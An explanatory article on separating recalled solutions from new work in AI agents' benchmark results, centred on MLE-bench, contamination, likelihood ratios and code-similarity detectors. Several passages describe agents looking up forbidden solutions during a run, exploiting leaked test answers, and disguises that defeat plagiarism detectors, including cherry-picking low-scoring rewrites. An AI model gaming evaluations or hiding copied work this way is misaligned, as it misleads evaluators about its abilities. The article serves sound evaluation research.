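# Telling recalled solutions from new work in AI agents' research

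## What counts as recall in an agent's research work

AI developers and outside researchers test AI agents on research tasks to learn how much scientific and engineering work the agents can do alone. An agent here is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a shell, an editor or a browser. Many of the tasks come from past research, which provides known answers to grade against. But those answers are often public, and language models train on much of the public web. An agent that succeeds may have worked out the solution, or it may have reproduced the solution, or its decisive idea, from its training data. The second case is recall, and it is a much weaker sign of how the agent would do on a problem that nobody has solved.

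A score alone cannot separate recalled solutions from new work. Most of the evidence comes from the trace, the full record of a run, which contains the agent's written reasoning, its commands, the tools' outputs, the intermediate files and the final result. The post *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes 6,390 traces that the institute gathered from agents built on nine models as they attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks. Many were as long as a novel. The institute reads them because a pass rate shows how often an agent fails but not why. A pass rate doesn't show why an agent succeeds either.

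### MLE-bench, a running example

Kaggle is a website where organisations post a dataset and a prediction problem, and teams compete for the best score. Winners often publish their code or describe their approach in the site's forums. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) turned 75 finished Kaggle competitions into a test for agents. They started from 5,673 competitions, dropped those set up by community members, which were less carefully vetted, and screened the remaining 586 by hand.

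Each task consists of the competition's description, its data, a grading program and a copy of the human leaderboard. Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret, so for many competitions Chan and colleagues split a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it. In their experiments the agent had up to 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor, and it submitted a file of predictions. A checking tool confirmed that the file was valid but gave no score. The grading program then ranked the predictions on the human leaderboard and awarded a bronze, silver or gold medal as if the agent had competed at the time. In a contest with 1,000 teams or more, a place in the top 10% earns at least a bronze. The main result is the share of attempts that win any medal.

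Two rules are relevant to recall. The first requires the predictions to come from a separate model that the agent builds, so the agent may not fill in answers from its own knowledge. The second forbids the agent from looking at other people's solutions.

Chan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, built *MLE-bench* partly to gauge how far AI could automate AI research. They wrote that a model able to solve a large fraction of it could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. That inference is weaker if the model is recalling solutions, which matters more now that scores have risen. The best agent in 2024 won medals in 16.9% of competitions, while the top entry on the project page's leaderboard, from February 2026, stands at 77.8%. Elaborate software around the model no longer seems necessary either. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and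 Abbé, 2026) reports a medal rate of 55.7% on 14 of the competitions with a single plain coding agent.

Chan and colleagues checked for contamination, which occurs when exposure to a test's tasks or solutions raises a model's score above what it would get on new tasks. They compared submitted code with public notebooks, disguised the task descriptions, and measured how familiar GPT-4o was with the winners' posts. They found no systematic inflation of GPT-4o's scores, but they did not guarantee the same for later models and conceded that reuse of high-level strategies is hard to detect.

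### Five origins of a good result

In a hypothetical past competition, teams forecast daily electricity demand in 400 shops. The winning team noticed that ordinary models forecast poorly around public holidays, and corrected this by comparing each holiday with the same holiday a year earlier. Its published code blended two forecasts with a weight of 0.37. Some years later, an agent entered the competition and won gold.

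If the agent wrote out the winners' code nearly word for word, including the weight of 0.37, without trying any other value, this is *verbatim recall*. If it wrote new code with a different library but went straight to the holiday comparison because the winners' forum post was in the model's training data, this is *strategy recall*, where only the approach comes from memory. If it found the winners' notebook during the run, through a web search or in a folder that was not cleared, and adapted it, this is *run-time lookup*.

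The agent may also have found its solution without drawing on the winners' work. If it trained a simple model, plotted the errors, saw them cluster around holidays and devised the same fix, that is *independent convergence*. It is *new work* if the agent noticed that shops on the same street gain and lose customers together, a pattern that no published solution uses, and built a better forecast on it.

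A flaw in the task can also produce a high score without any recall. OpenAI lists several MLE-bench competitions whose files give away the test answers. In one, about requests for free pizza, a single field reveals the outcome. The 77.8% entry is marked for known leakage of this kind, and the best unmarked entries score 61.3%.

Strategy recall and independent convergence are the hardest pair to tell apart, because they can end in identical code. Newton and Leibniz arrived at calculus separately, and convergence is far more common among competitors with the same data and tools. A review of contest methods on DrivenData's blog recommends LightGBM and XGBoost, two programs that predict by combining many decision trees, for nearly everything outside images and language. It also notes that both appear across competition solutions. An agent that picks LightGBM for a table of shop data has made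 the same choice most entrants would make.

### When known methods are legitimate

In practice, an agent's solution seldom comes from a single source. The agent may recall the general approach, look up a library's documentation, and find the best settings by experiment. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models three times on each of 36 long research and engineering tasks. They took each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all, and had language models judge how novel these were. Three qualified as novel approaches. The strongest solutions mainly adapted or combined established techniques.

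*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) found that GPT-5's solutions to machine-learning engineering tasks differed more from earlier human solutions than those of human medal winners did. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but the two are compatible because a program can differ from every notebook written for one competition and still consist of textbook techniques. Among the human medallists, gold solutions were more novel on average than silver ones, and silver more than bronze, but the agents' extra novelty brought no comparable gain in results. Unfamiliar code is therefore weak evidence of a good new idea.

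An agent that applies the right known method to a customer's data has done its job, just as engineers do when they draw on published work. Whether recall matters depends on what is claimed from the result. *AgentGA* (2026), which introduces an agent system and tests it on Kaggle competitions, says that its scores measure performance given whatever public knowledge the underlying models bring, not the ability to solve each task from scratch. Under that reading, a score is still valid even with a good deal of recall. Recall does invalidate a claim that the agent discovered a method, and it partly undermines a claim about unseen problems. The forecast that MLE-bench is meant to support, about agents speeding up AI research, is largely a claim about unseen problems.

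### In the training data, reproducible, or used

People arguing about contamination often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the solution was in the training data, whether the model can reproduce it, and whether the agent used it in a given run.

Models have probably trained on material from many of the competitions in MLE-bench. Chan and colleagues accept that models may have trained on all public Kaggle material, even the datasets. Keeping a test private would not fully solve the problem. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways exposure gets past safeguards, separates direct exposure, where the test items themselves entered the training data, from derivative exposure, where only their source material did. For example, models may have trained on the published case reports used to build a private clinical genomics test, even though nobody leaked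 the test itself.

Researchers can test whether a model can reproduce a solution by asking for it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studies agents that try to work out which internal parts of a language model perform a given task, using published findings as the answer key. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe one well-known finding without running any experiments, it named the exact components and the function of each. Yet the agent's runs also contained substantial hypotheses and experiments to test them, so a model that can recite the answer may still have done the work. A model that cannot recite a solution may still remember its main idea.

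A model can memorise material without using it. *Data Contamination* (2022) tested this in controlled experiments by training the language model BERT on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled test examples, then comparing its performance on examples it had seen and examples it had not. The paper measured memorisation by how much better the model filled in the labels of seen examples, and exploitation by how much better it did on them in the actual task. Memorisation did not guarantee exploitation, and the size of both effects depended on details such as where in the training data the test examples appeared.

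In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much training on the answers raises newer models' scores. He wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one from public information. For each model and programming language, he trained two versions, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so for every task one version had been trained on the answer and the other had not. This training raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, from a chance level of about 25%, even though each training record appeared 32 times. Singh applied the extra training at reduced strength, so the size of the gain does not carry over to other models. The experiment does show that a model can be trained on an answer many times and still usually get the question wrong.

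Lookup during a run raises the same issue. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) point out that a suspicious trace is evidence that the agent was exposed to an answer, but does not by itself show that its success depended on that answer. Their test is to run the same question with a planted correct answer and again with a planted wrong one. If the agent succeeds with the correct answer and fails with the wrong one, it was relying on what was planted.

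*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) treats the three questions separately. Its 52 tasks are built from the public records of real laboratories. The agent receives what the laboratory knew at some point, designs experiments, and gets readings from a simulated version of that laboratory. Because the records are public, training exposure is possible for every task. To see what the models could reproduce, Wan and Zhu questioned them without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the source's conclusion for none of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 for one. Fable could name the source of some others, but it scored no higher on them.

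Wan and Zhu changed the hidden facts of the laboratory but left the agent's starting documents unchanged, so an agent working from memory would report the published conclusion instead of the one its experimental results supported. The agent's conclusion matched the new facts in 8 of the 10 altered laboratories that allowed a verdict. In the other two, the agent got only the direction of the change right or reached a consistent conclusion without verifying it. This is good evidence, though from a small number of cases, that the agent was not recalling its conclusions. It is weaker evidence that the agent was not recalling its strategy, because an agent could remember which experiment to run and still report the result honestly.

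### Weighing a test result

Every method for detecting recall makes mistakes, so its results have to be weighed as evidence. Forensic scientists have an established way to do this. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, tells experts to assess how much more probable an observation would be if one account were true than if the alternative were. The ratio of the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. By this standard, a test result is evidence of recall only to the extent that it is more probable if the agent recalled the solution than if it worked independently.

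In the electricity competition, suppose that 80% of agents recalling the winning solution would use LightGBM, and 75% of agents working independently would too. The ratio is about 1.07, so the use of LightGBM is almost no evidence of recall. Suppose also that the weight of 0.37 would appear in 30% of recalled solutions and 0.5% of independent ones. The ratio is 60, so that weight alone is strong evidence of recall.

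Converting a likelihood ratio into a probability of recall requires the base rate, which is the share of runs that rely on recall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs rely on recall, and a detector flags 60% of those and 5% of the others. It then flags 60 recalled runs and 45 independent ones, so a flagged run has a 57% chance (60/105) of being recalled. An unflagged run has a 4.5% chance (40/895). The chance that a flagged run is independent is 43%, even though the detector flags only 5% of independent runs. Mistaking the 5% for the 43% is the prosecutor's fallacy.

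The same detector gives very different answers at other base rates:

| Runs that rely on recall | Probability of recall if flagged | Probability of recall if unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 92% | 30% |

Nobody knows the base rate of recall for a frontier model on MLE-bench, so a careful report gives the detector's false-alarm and detection rates so that readers can try several base rates. The false-alarm rate has to come from a null baseline, which is the similarity found between works known to be independent. The detection rate has to come from known cases of recall, and it depends on which kinds of recall those cases include. If 60 of the 100 recalled runs were verbatim and 40 were strategy recall, a code-comparison tool might catch all of the verbatim cases and none of the others. Its detection rate would be 60%, but every recalled run it missed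 would be strategy recall.

Anyone judging whether an agent recalled a solution also needs to name the alternative explanation. Code that closely matches a published notebook is much more likely under verbatim recall than under independent convergence, but it is just as likely if the agent downloaded the notebook during the run. The Regulator's guidance makes a similar distinction between where a trace material came from and what a person did. Matching code can establish that a passage came from the notebook, but finding out how it got there requires the agent's trace of the run.

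Combining tests helps when their errors are independent. In the example, the starting odds of recall are 1:9 and the detector's likelihood ratio is 12. A flag raises the odds to 12:9, and a flag from a second, equally good detector would raise them to 16:1, or 94%. But two tools that compare the same code in similar ways tend to raise the same false alarms, so the second flag adds little.

Counting the medals that involved recall gives a range for an agent's benchmark score without it. Suppose an agent wins medals in 60 of 100 runs, and recall contributed to 6 of those medals. Removing all six leaves a medal rate of 54%, but the agent might have won some of them without recall. Its medal rate without recall is therefore between 54% and 60%, provided that recall never caused it to miss a medal.

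## How code-similarity detectors work

Programming teachers have long used software to find copied homework. The software ranks every pair of submissions by similarity, and the teacher reads the most suspicious pairs. Researchers now use three of these detectors, MOSS, JPlag and Dolos, to check whether code written by an AI comes from a published source. In *MLE-bench*, Chan and colleagues use Dolos to compare an agent's code with the top 50 notebooks from the same competition. They disqualify any attempt that has a similarity score over 60% with any of those notebooks.

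The meaning of that 60% depends on how Dolos breaks a program into pieces and how it turns the number of shared pieces into a percentage.

### From code to fingerprints

Renaming the variables would hide a copy from a detector that compared programs as plain text. The detector Dolos therefore first parses the code into a syntax tree, which represents how statements and expressions nest. It then masks the names, the comments and the contents of text strings, as Maertens, Van Neyghem and colleagues (2024) explain in *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos*. This leaves a sequence of tokens that record only the type of each element, such as "name" or "plus sign".

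The detector next converts every run of k consecutive tokens (a k-gram) into a number, its hash. Identical k-grams always have the same hash, and different ones almost never do, so the detector can compare numbers instead of code. Because k-grams overlap, a file has nearly as many of them as it has tokens. Detectors therefore keep only a sample of the hashes, called the file's fingerprints.

The way a detector samples hashes affects which copies it can find. If it keeps every tenth hash, one extra token at the top of a copied file shifts all the positions, and the two samples may have nothing in common. Keeping only hashes divisible by some fixed number avoids this but can leave long gaps. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003) tried this on 500,000 web pages in *Winnowing*, keeping about one hash in 50. They found a stretch of almost 30,000 characters with no kept hashes, so copying text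 from that stretch would not have produced a match.

Their own method, winnowing, slides a window of w hashes along the sequence and keeps the smallest hash in each window. If two are equally small, it keeps the one further right. Neighbouring windows usually have the same smallest hash, so the sample stays small. On random data, winnowing keeps 2/(w + 1) of the hashes, and Schleimer and colleagues proved that no method that chooses by a window's contents alone can keep fewer than 1.5/(w + 1). The blog post *Measuring code similarity* gives Dolos's default window as 17, so it would keep about one hash in nine.

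A tiny example uses k = 3 and w = 3. In the electricity competition, the agent's script contains the line `pred = 0.37 * a + 0.63 * b`. With names and numbers masked, it has nine tokens and seven k-grams, which get these invented hashes:

| Position | k-gram | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `name = number` | 52 |
| 2 | `= number *` | 31 |
| 3 | `number * name` | 18 |
| 4 | `* name +` | 77 |
| 5 | `name + number` | 64 |
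| 6 | `+ number *` | 25 |
| 7 | `number * name` | 18 |

The five windows are (52, 31, 18), (31, 18, 77), (18, 77, 64), (77, 64, 25) and (64, 25, 18). The detector selects the 18 at position 3 from each of the first three windows but stores it only once. It selects 25 from the fourth window and the 18 at position 7 from the fifth. The line's fingerprints are 18, 25 and 18.

A published notebook contains the line `return 0.5 * m1 + 0.5 * m2`. Its first k-gram, `return number *`, has a hash of 40. The remaining hashes, 18, 77, 64, 25 and 18, are the same as those from position 3 onward in the agent's line. Winnowing again selects 18, 25 and 18, so all three fingerprints match.

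Winnowing guarantees a match like this whenever two files share a run of at least w + k − 1 tokens, which is five in the example. A run of that length contains w consecutive k-grams, and their hashes fill a whole window in both files. The choice of hash depends only on the window's contents, so the detector keeps the same hash in both files. The two lines share a run of seven tokens, so a match was certain.

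Nobody copied anything here, though, because a weighted average of two forecasts is one of the most common lines in Kaggle notebooks. Real detectors use a much larger k to avoid such matches. Schleimer and colleagues report, from informal trials with MOSS, that each kind of document has a value of k at which most matches come from copying, and that a slightly smaller k produces many obvious false matches. MOSS can also ignore code that the teacher gave to the whole class. A comparison of Kaggle scripts would likewise need to ignore the competition's starter code.

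Masking also removes some of the best evidence. The weight of 0.37, which was strong evidence of recall in the earlier example, is replaced with "number", though a person comparing the two scripts would notice it at once. Some detectors do mask this much. Matches in PyReprism, another winnowing tool, survive changes to literal values as well as to names, according to its manual, *Fingerprinting & similarity*.

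### Tiling, trees, graphs and embeddings

JPlag also converts programs into tokens, but it uses all of them instead of a sample. Its method, greedy string tiling, finds the longest run of tokens that the two programs share and marks it as covered. It repeats this with the remaining tokens until no shared run reaches a minimum length. The score depends on the proportion of tokens covered. The default minimum for Python is 12 tokens, according to *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026). Moving a function to another part of the file hardly affects the score, because a run can match anywhere. But inserting a harmless statement after every ten tokens or so keeps every run below the minimum.

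Other methods compare the structure of the programs. One method counts how many nodes must be added, removed or relabelled to turn one program's syntax tree into the other's. An inserted statement then counts as a small change and leaves the rest of the match intact.

Data-flow comparison instead uses a graph of which statements depend on the results of others. Swapping two statements that don't depend on each other leaves the graph unchanged. Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, test a version of JPlag that builds a similar graph before comparing programs. It deletes statements whose results are never used and puts the rest in a standard order.

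Some detectors compare code embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces from pieces of code. The network is trained to give similar lists to code that does similar things, and the detector measures how close the lists are. This method can match programs that look nothing alike because it doesn't need matching tokens, but it gives the reader no matching passage to check.

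Software engineers sort copied code into four types of clone, which show where each method stops working:

| Clone type | What differs from the original | Example from the electricity competition | What catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layout and comments at most | The agent writes out the winners' script | All of these methods |
| 2 | Names and literal values | `holiday_ratio` becomes `x1`, and 0.37 becomes 0.4 | All of these methods, after masking |
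| 3 | Some statements added, removed or changed | The agent inserts data checks between copied steps | Token methods if long runs survive; tree and graph methods more reliably |
| 4 | The whole structure; only the function is the same | The agent does the holiday correction with a database query instead of a loop | Embeddings, some of the time |

Type 4 clones have been hard for language models to recognise too. Moumoula and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Zhang and Saber in which GPT-3.5 found 7% of them and GPT-4 found 23%. Both models are far out of date, so current models may do much better.

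### How the formula changes the score

Suppose an agent's script has 400 fingerprints, and the agent copied all of it from a notebook with 4,000. The two files share 400 fingerprints, which a detector can turn into a score in several ways.

A copied script's similarity score depends on the measure used. Suppose a script with 400 distinct fingerprints is copied in full into a file that has 4,000 in total. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared fingerprints by the number of distinct fingerprints across both files, giving 400/4,000, or 10%. Dice similarity divides twice the shared count by the sum of the two files' counts, giving 800/4,400, or about 18%. Containment divides the shared count by the smaller file's count, giving 400/400, or 100%.

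Dolos adds up the shared fingerprints in each file and divides by the total number of fingerprints in both. When every shared fingerprint occurs equally often in the two files, this is the Dice formula. If a script is copied entirely from a source r times as large, the score is 2/(1 + r), which falls to 60% when r is 2.33. An agent that copies its entire script from a notebook two and a half times as long therefore scores about 57%, which is below the 60% threshold of the MLE-bench check.

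| Formula | Score in the example | Size of source at which a full copy falls to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.10 | 1.67 times the script |
| Dice (Dolos) | 0.18 | 2.33 times |
| Mean of the two files' shared portions | 0.55 | 5 times |
| Containment | 1.00 | Never |

Moumoula and colleagues use the mean of the two shared portions for their JPlag scores, so a score of 50% in their study is not the same as 50% from Dolos.

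A large size difference is quite likely on Kaggle, where a notebook often includes charts, explanations in code and abandoned experiments. An agent that recalls only the part that makes the predictions writes a much shorter script. Copying from several sources also lowers the score. If a script takes 100 fingerprints from each of four 400-fingerprint notebooks, it scores only 25% against any one of them, although none of its code is original.

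Containment accounts for differences in file size, and it can be calculated from the shared fingerprint counts that Dolos exports for each file. But it gives high scores to short scripts. If a script has 20 fingerprints and 14 of them come from loading a table and training LightGBM in the usual way, it may score 70% against any long notebook that does the same. A sensible check would require a minimum number of shared fingerprints as well as a high percentage, and would compare the result with a baseline from scripts written independently for the same task.

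### Thresholds and error rates

According to Maertens and colleagues, the best threshold for a set of programs depends on the size of the files, the programming language and how many different solutions the task allows. Dolos picks a starting threshold for each collection based on how similar each file is to its closest match. If some students have copied, these similarities should form two humps, one at low similarity for independent work and one at high similarity for copies, and Dolos places the threshold where they cross. Chan and colleagues instead apply a 60% threshold to all 75 competitions, which range from image recognition to tables of sales.

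The makers of MOSS, Schleimer and colleagues, describe it as almost free of errors and write that nobody had reported a false positive in years of service. They use "false positive" to mean two different passages with the same hash. They did not measure how often independently written programs share enough code to look copied. Measuring that requires pairs of programs whose origins are known.

Sağlam and Schmid ran such an experiment with JPlag on six sets of student programs, making more than four million comparisons. They took real homework and disguised it automatically, by inserting useless statements, by reorganising the code without changing what it does, or by asking GPT-4 to rewrite it. They don't give a single error rate, because they think it would depend too much on an arbitrary threshold. Instead, they compare the scores of disguised copies with those of independent programs.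 The table gives the lowest and highest median among the sets tested:

| Pair of programs | Median JPlag similarity |
|---|---|
| Two independent student programs | 0–16% |
| A program and its copy with inserted statements | 5–20% |
| A program and its reorganised copy | 14–35% |
| A program and its copy rewritten by GPT-4 | 20–67% |

In one set, copies with inserted statements had a lower median similarity score than independent programs, so the scores were useless for finding them. GPT-4's rewrites were generally easier to catch, but results varied a lot by assignment and prompt. The 15 prompts ranged from small structural changes to a full reimplementation. In four of the five sets, the median rewrite scored below 60%.

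Defences work best against the disguise they were designed for. Removing unused statements and restoring a standard order raised the median similarity for copies with inserted statements to at least 97% in the four sets of Java programs, but made no meaningful difference for GPT-4's rewrites. A more general defence joins neighbouring matches separated by small gaps. It raised the medians for GPT-4's rewrites to between 23% and 84%, and also raised those for independent programs by up to 6.6 percentage points.

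Sağlam and Schmid also had GPT-4 write 50 programs from scratch for each of three assignments. The median similarity between pairs of these programs was 20% to 33%, compared with 0% to 6% for pairs of human solutions to the same assignments. The programs were similar because GPT-4 tends to write similar code each time, not because it copied one from another. A null baseline built from human programs may therefore be too low for code written by models, in which case a detector that uses it would raise more false alarms than expected.

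### Whole projects rewritten by agents

In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's encoding, released a new version under a more permissive licence. A coding agent had rewritten the library from scratch. The library's original author objected that the old licence still applied, and the maintainer replied that JPlag had measured at most 1.29% similarity with the previous version.

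Moumoula and colleagues tested how much a low score like this proves. They gave three agents, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus, the complete source code of six open-source projects and told them to rebuild each one with a new architecture. Each agent rebuilt every project three times and tried to repair each version until it passed a fixed set of tests. Of the 54 rewrites, 46 passed all the tests.

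The median similarity to the original was 12.6%, and 42 of the 54 rewrites scored below 25%. In five of the six projects, no rewrite scored above 48.2%, so a 60% threshold would have missed all 45 rewrites from those projects, even though the agents could see the original.

As a baseline for unrelated code, Moumoula and colleagues used JPlag to compare rewrites of different projects with each other, and no pair scored above 10.5%. But 22 of the 54 rewrites scored no higher than that against their own originals. A score that low is thus about 2.5 times as likely for unrelated code as for a ground-up rewrite (100% against 41%). If independence and rewriting were equally likely beforehand, the low score would raise the probability of independence from 50% to 71%. That figure is probably too high, because independent programs for the same task are likely to have more in common than programs for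 different tasks.

The scores also varied from run to run. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote a project for setting up private networks three times, with similarity scores of 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. For every combination of project and agent, at least one of the three runs scored below 25%. Someone who wanted to claim independence could run the agent three times and publish the version with the lowest score, so Moumoula and colleagues recommend asking how many runs there were and how the published one was chosen.

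Unlike agents in a Kaggle competition, these agents were told to change the architecture. When Moumoula and colleagues asked five agents to rewrite one project line by line and keep its file layout, the median similarity was 64%. Verbatim recall in a competition would probably look more like this line-by-line rewrite than like a ground-up one. A high score is therefore good evidence of copying if the shared code goes beyond what the task requires, but a low score is weak evidence either way.

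### Why detectors miss strategy recall

An agent that recalls only a strategy writes its own code, so its script is at most a Type 4 clone of the published one. Better detection of Type 4 clones would not establish whether the agent recalled the strategy, because an agent that found the same strategy independently could also produce such a clone. Even if an embedding model correctly matched two scripts on the holiday correction, the match would not show where the agent got the idea.

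The decisive idea is also often a small part of the script. Suppose the holiday correction accounts for 15 of the agent's 400 fingerprints, and the winners' notebook is the same size. If the agent reproduced the correction word for word and wrote everything else itself, the Dice score would be 30/800, or under 4%. A reader might still spot the correction in the matching passages, but not from the percentage alone.

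It seems more promising to compare details that survive a rewrite, such as the libraries, function names and constants a program uses. Moumoula and colleagues tried this on their 54 rewrites. On average, the rewrites kept 48% of a selected set of such details from their originals, while the unrelated projects contained only 13%. This difference looked like clear evidence of where the rewrites came from.

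But when one of the researchers wrote an independent program for each of the six tasks, the difference disappeared. This comparison used a slightly different set of details, of which the independent programs contained 50% and the rewrites 45%. Any face-swapping program, for example, needs much the same image libraries and model names. The comparison is small, with only one independent program per project, and the researcher who wrote them had read the originals. It still shows that a null baseline made from unrelated code can make the ordinary requirements of a task look like signs of copying.

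There is some direct evidence that models remember the logic of programs as well as their text. Meeus and others (2026), cited by Moumoula and colleagues, found that code models reproduce logic from their training data in different wording, and that measures of textual overlap fail to detect this.

In the rewriting experiment, the session records showed that the agents had the original code, but the similarity scores and surviving details did not. A session record can show that an agent opened a file during the run, but not that a notebook was in the model's training data.

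## Agents' code compared with published solutions

Researchers have compared agents' code with published solutions to machine-learning contests, security flaws and other software tasks, and most found few close matches. Security patches are the exception. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that about a quarter of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own, and treated this as a sign of memorisation. Interpreting either result requires knowing how similar independent solutions to the same task would be, which most of these researchers did not measure.

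### Medal-winning code on MLE-bench

In 2024, Chan and colleagues ran the plagiarism detector Dolos on every submission that won a medal and found no plagiarism. For the agents built on GPT-4o and o1-preview, they also plotted each medal-winning submission's similarity to the closest of the competition's top 50 notebooks, and none exceeded the 60% threshold. The plot covers about 440 submissions, since GPT-4o attempted each competition 36 times with a medal rate of 8.7%, and o1-preview attempted each 16 times with a medal rate of 16.9%.

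This is good evidence that the two agents did not win by submitting popular notebooks nearly unchanged. It is weaker evidence about partial copying, because a script copied from a much longer notebook can score below 60%. The code detector also cannot compare a program with prose, so it cannot show whether the agents recalled strategies from the winners' forum posts, which Chan and colleagues named as a possible source. Chan and colleagues also did not report how similar two human entrants' notebooks usually are, so there is no baseline for judging the 60% threshold.

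They also had to leave out Gemini 1.5 Pro because the service repeatedly blocked its outputs as "recitation". The blocks do not show what the model was reciting, which could have been a winning notebook or a standard passage from a library's manual. But a check that covers only models whose outputs were not blocked could miss the worst cases of recall.

### A baseline of human solutions

Brilliantov and colleagues checked a newer agent, their own Malena. They collected 1,350 human solutions to 30 of the MLE-bench competitions and compared them with snapshots of the code Malena wrote during its runs. They used Dolos to find the matches but scored each pair by containment, because Malena's files are much shorter than most Kaggle notebooks. As a null baseline, they compared the human solutions with each other.

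| Containment | Median | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human solutions (473,850 pairs) | 0.008 | 0.077 | 0.143 | 0.453 |
| Malena's code and a human solution (924,750 pairs) | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.020 |

Brilliantov and colleagues flagged a pair only if it exceeded the human 95th percentile on two measures, containment and the length of the longest matching run of tokens. None of the 924,750 pairs did. They concluded that the results looked like independently written code.

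The table pairs every snapshot with every human solution, so most pairs come from two different competitions, where nobody would expect a match. A second check, described below, compared only code from the same competition, which gave 62,207 pairs. If both checks used the same files, only about 7% of the pairs in the table could reveal a recalled solution.

This dilution makes the percentiles hard to interpret. One per cent of Malena's pairs, or about 9,200, have a containment above 0.020. If all of those come from shared competitions, they make up 15% of the shared-competition pairs, and the 99th percentile does not show how far above 0.020 they are. The absence of flags is more informative, because Brilliantov and colleagues applied the same thresholds to every pair, so adding unrelated pairs does not prevent a suspicious one from being flagged. Unrelated pairs in the human baseline also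 lower the thresholds, which makes a flag more likely.

Copying among humans, by contrast, raises the thresholds and makes the test more lenient. Kaggle entrants often start from someone else's public notebook, so many pairs of human solutions are not independent. About 4,700 human pairs have a containment above 0.453, far more than one would expect from people working separately. A baseline limited to independent solutions to the same competition would avoid both problems, but Brilliantov and colleagues do not report one.

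The flagging rule could also miss a short recalled passage. Suppose that in the electricity competition Malena wrote a 3,000-token script that included a 150-token holiday correction recalled word for word. If nothing else matched, containment in the winners' longer notebook would be about 5%, well below the 14.3% threshold, so the rule would not flag the pair regardless of the length of the matching run.

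Malena also seems to write code differently from Kaggle entrants. Its median containment is a quarter of the human median, and most of the pairs behind both medians come from different competitions, so some of the gap between agent and human code is unrelated to whether the agent recalled solutions. Comparing Malena's same-competition pairs with its different-competition pairs would largely remove this difference in style.

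For the second check, Brilliantov and colleagues split each file into overlapping pieces, computed an embedding for each piece and compared files in two main ways. One compares each file's average embedding. The other, Chamfer similarity, finds the closest match in the other file for each piece and averages the similarity scores.

| Same-competition pairs | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
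|---|---|---|---|
| Average of pieces: two human solutions | 0.735 | 0.909 | 0.968 |
| Average of pieces: Malena and a human solution | 0.773 | 0.896 | 0.919 |
| Chamfer: two human solutions | 0.634 | 0.778 | 0.882 |
| Chamfer: Malena and a human solution | 0.638 | 0.726 | 0.746 |

A third version subtracts the similarity typical of files from different competitions, and it gives the same pattern. The most similar agent–human pairs are less alike than the most similar human–human pairs. This is further evidence against the agents' code being a near copy of published solutions, although copied notebooks inflate the human figures here too.

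The medians point slightly the other way. A typical program by Malena is at least as close to a human solution as two human solutions are to each other. Strategy recall could produce this, because an agent that remembers the usual winning approach would write code moderately similar to many notebooks. An agent that makes conventional choices could also produce it. Together, the two checks make it unlikely that Malena often reproduced whole solutions, but they are not a strong test for recalled passages or strategies.

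### Security patches that resemble the developers' fixes

Developers who fix a security flaw in an open-source program usually publish the fix along with the code. Shen and colleagues tested whether agents reproduce such fixes. They used SEC-bench, an existing set of 300 tasks built from public flaws in C and C++ programs. The agent receives the program, an input that crashes the program, and a report listing the functions that were running when it crashed. The agent passes if its patched program no longer crashes on that input. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 97.3% of the tasks with the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

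To compare patches, Shen and colleagues devised a measure called DiffBLEU. Ordinary text comparison works badly for patches, which mix added and removed lines and often make sense only alongside the code around them. DiffBLEU therefore combines four scores, each between 0 and 1:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU + 0.3 × BLEU_w + 0.2 × Match_ast + 0.2 × Match_df

| Term | What it measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
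| BLEU | Share of the agent's short token sequences that also occur in the developers' patch | Changed lines |
| BLEU_w | The same, with more weight on the language's keywords | Changed lines |
| Match_ast | Share of the agent's syntax subtrees that also occur in the developers' version | Related control-flow code |
| Match_df | Share of the agent's data-flow links that also occur in the developers' version | Code that sets or uses the same variables |

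DiffBLEU labels tokens from added and removed lines differently before comparing the changed lines, so that adding a check never matches deleting one. It also removes comments and masks literal values such as numbers and error messages. Shen and colleagues call a patch memorised if it scores above 0.75.

This score depends heavily on where a patch changes the code. Both patches start from the same program, so if they change the same place, most of the surrounding code is identical. If the two context terms match perfectly, they contribute 0.4, and the two BLEU terms need to average only 0.58 for the patch to count as memorised.

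Shen and colleagues chose the threshold with one sample of 100 flaws and tested it on another. The model Kimi K2.6 wrote the patches, and three security researchers judged whether each one was substantially similar to the developers' patch. In the second sample, the researchers judged all of the patches above the 0.75 threshold to be similar, and 1.1% of those below it.

With 100 patches, a 1.1% rate means one miss among roughly 90 patches below the threshold, which leaves only about ten above it. The absence of false positives among those ten is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the true error rate could still be as high as 25%.

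The security researchers judged only how similar the patches were. Their judgements show that DiffBLEU can recognise similar patches, but nobody tested whether those patches came from training data. "Memorised" in the results of Shen and colleagues therefore means "similar to the developers' patch". They acknowledge that they cannot trace individual patches to the training data of commercial models, which is not public.

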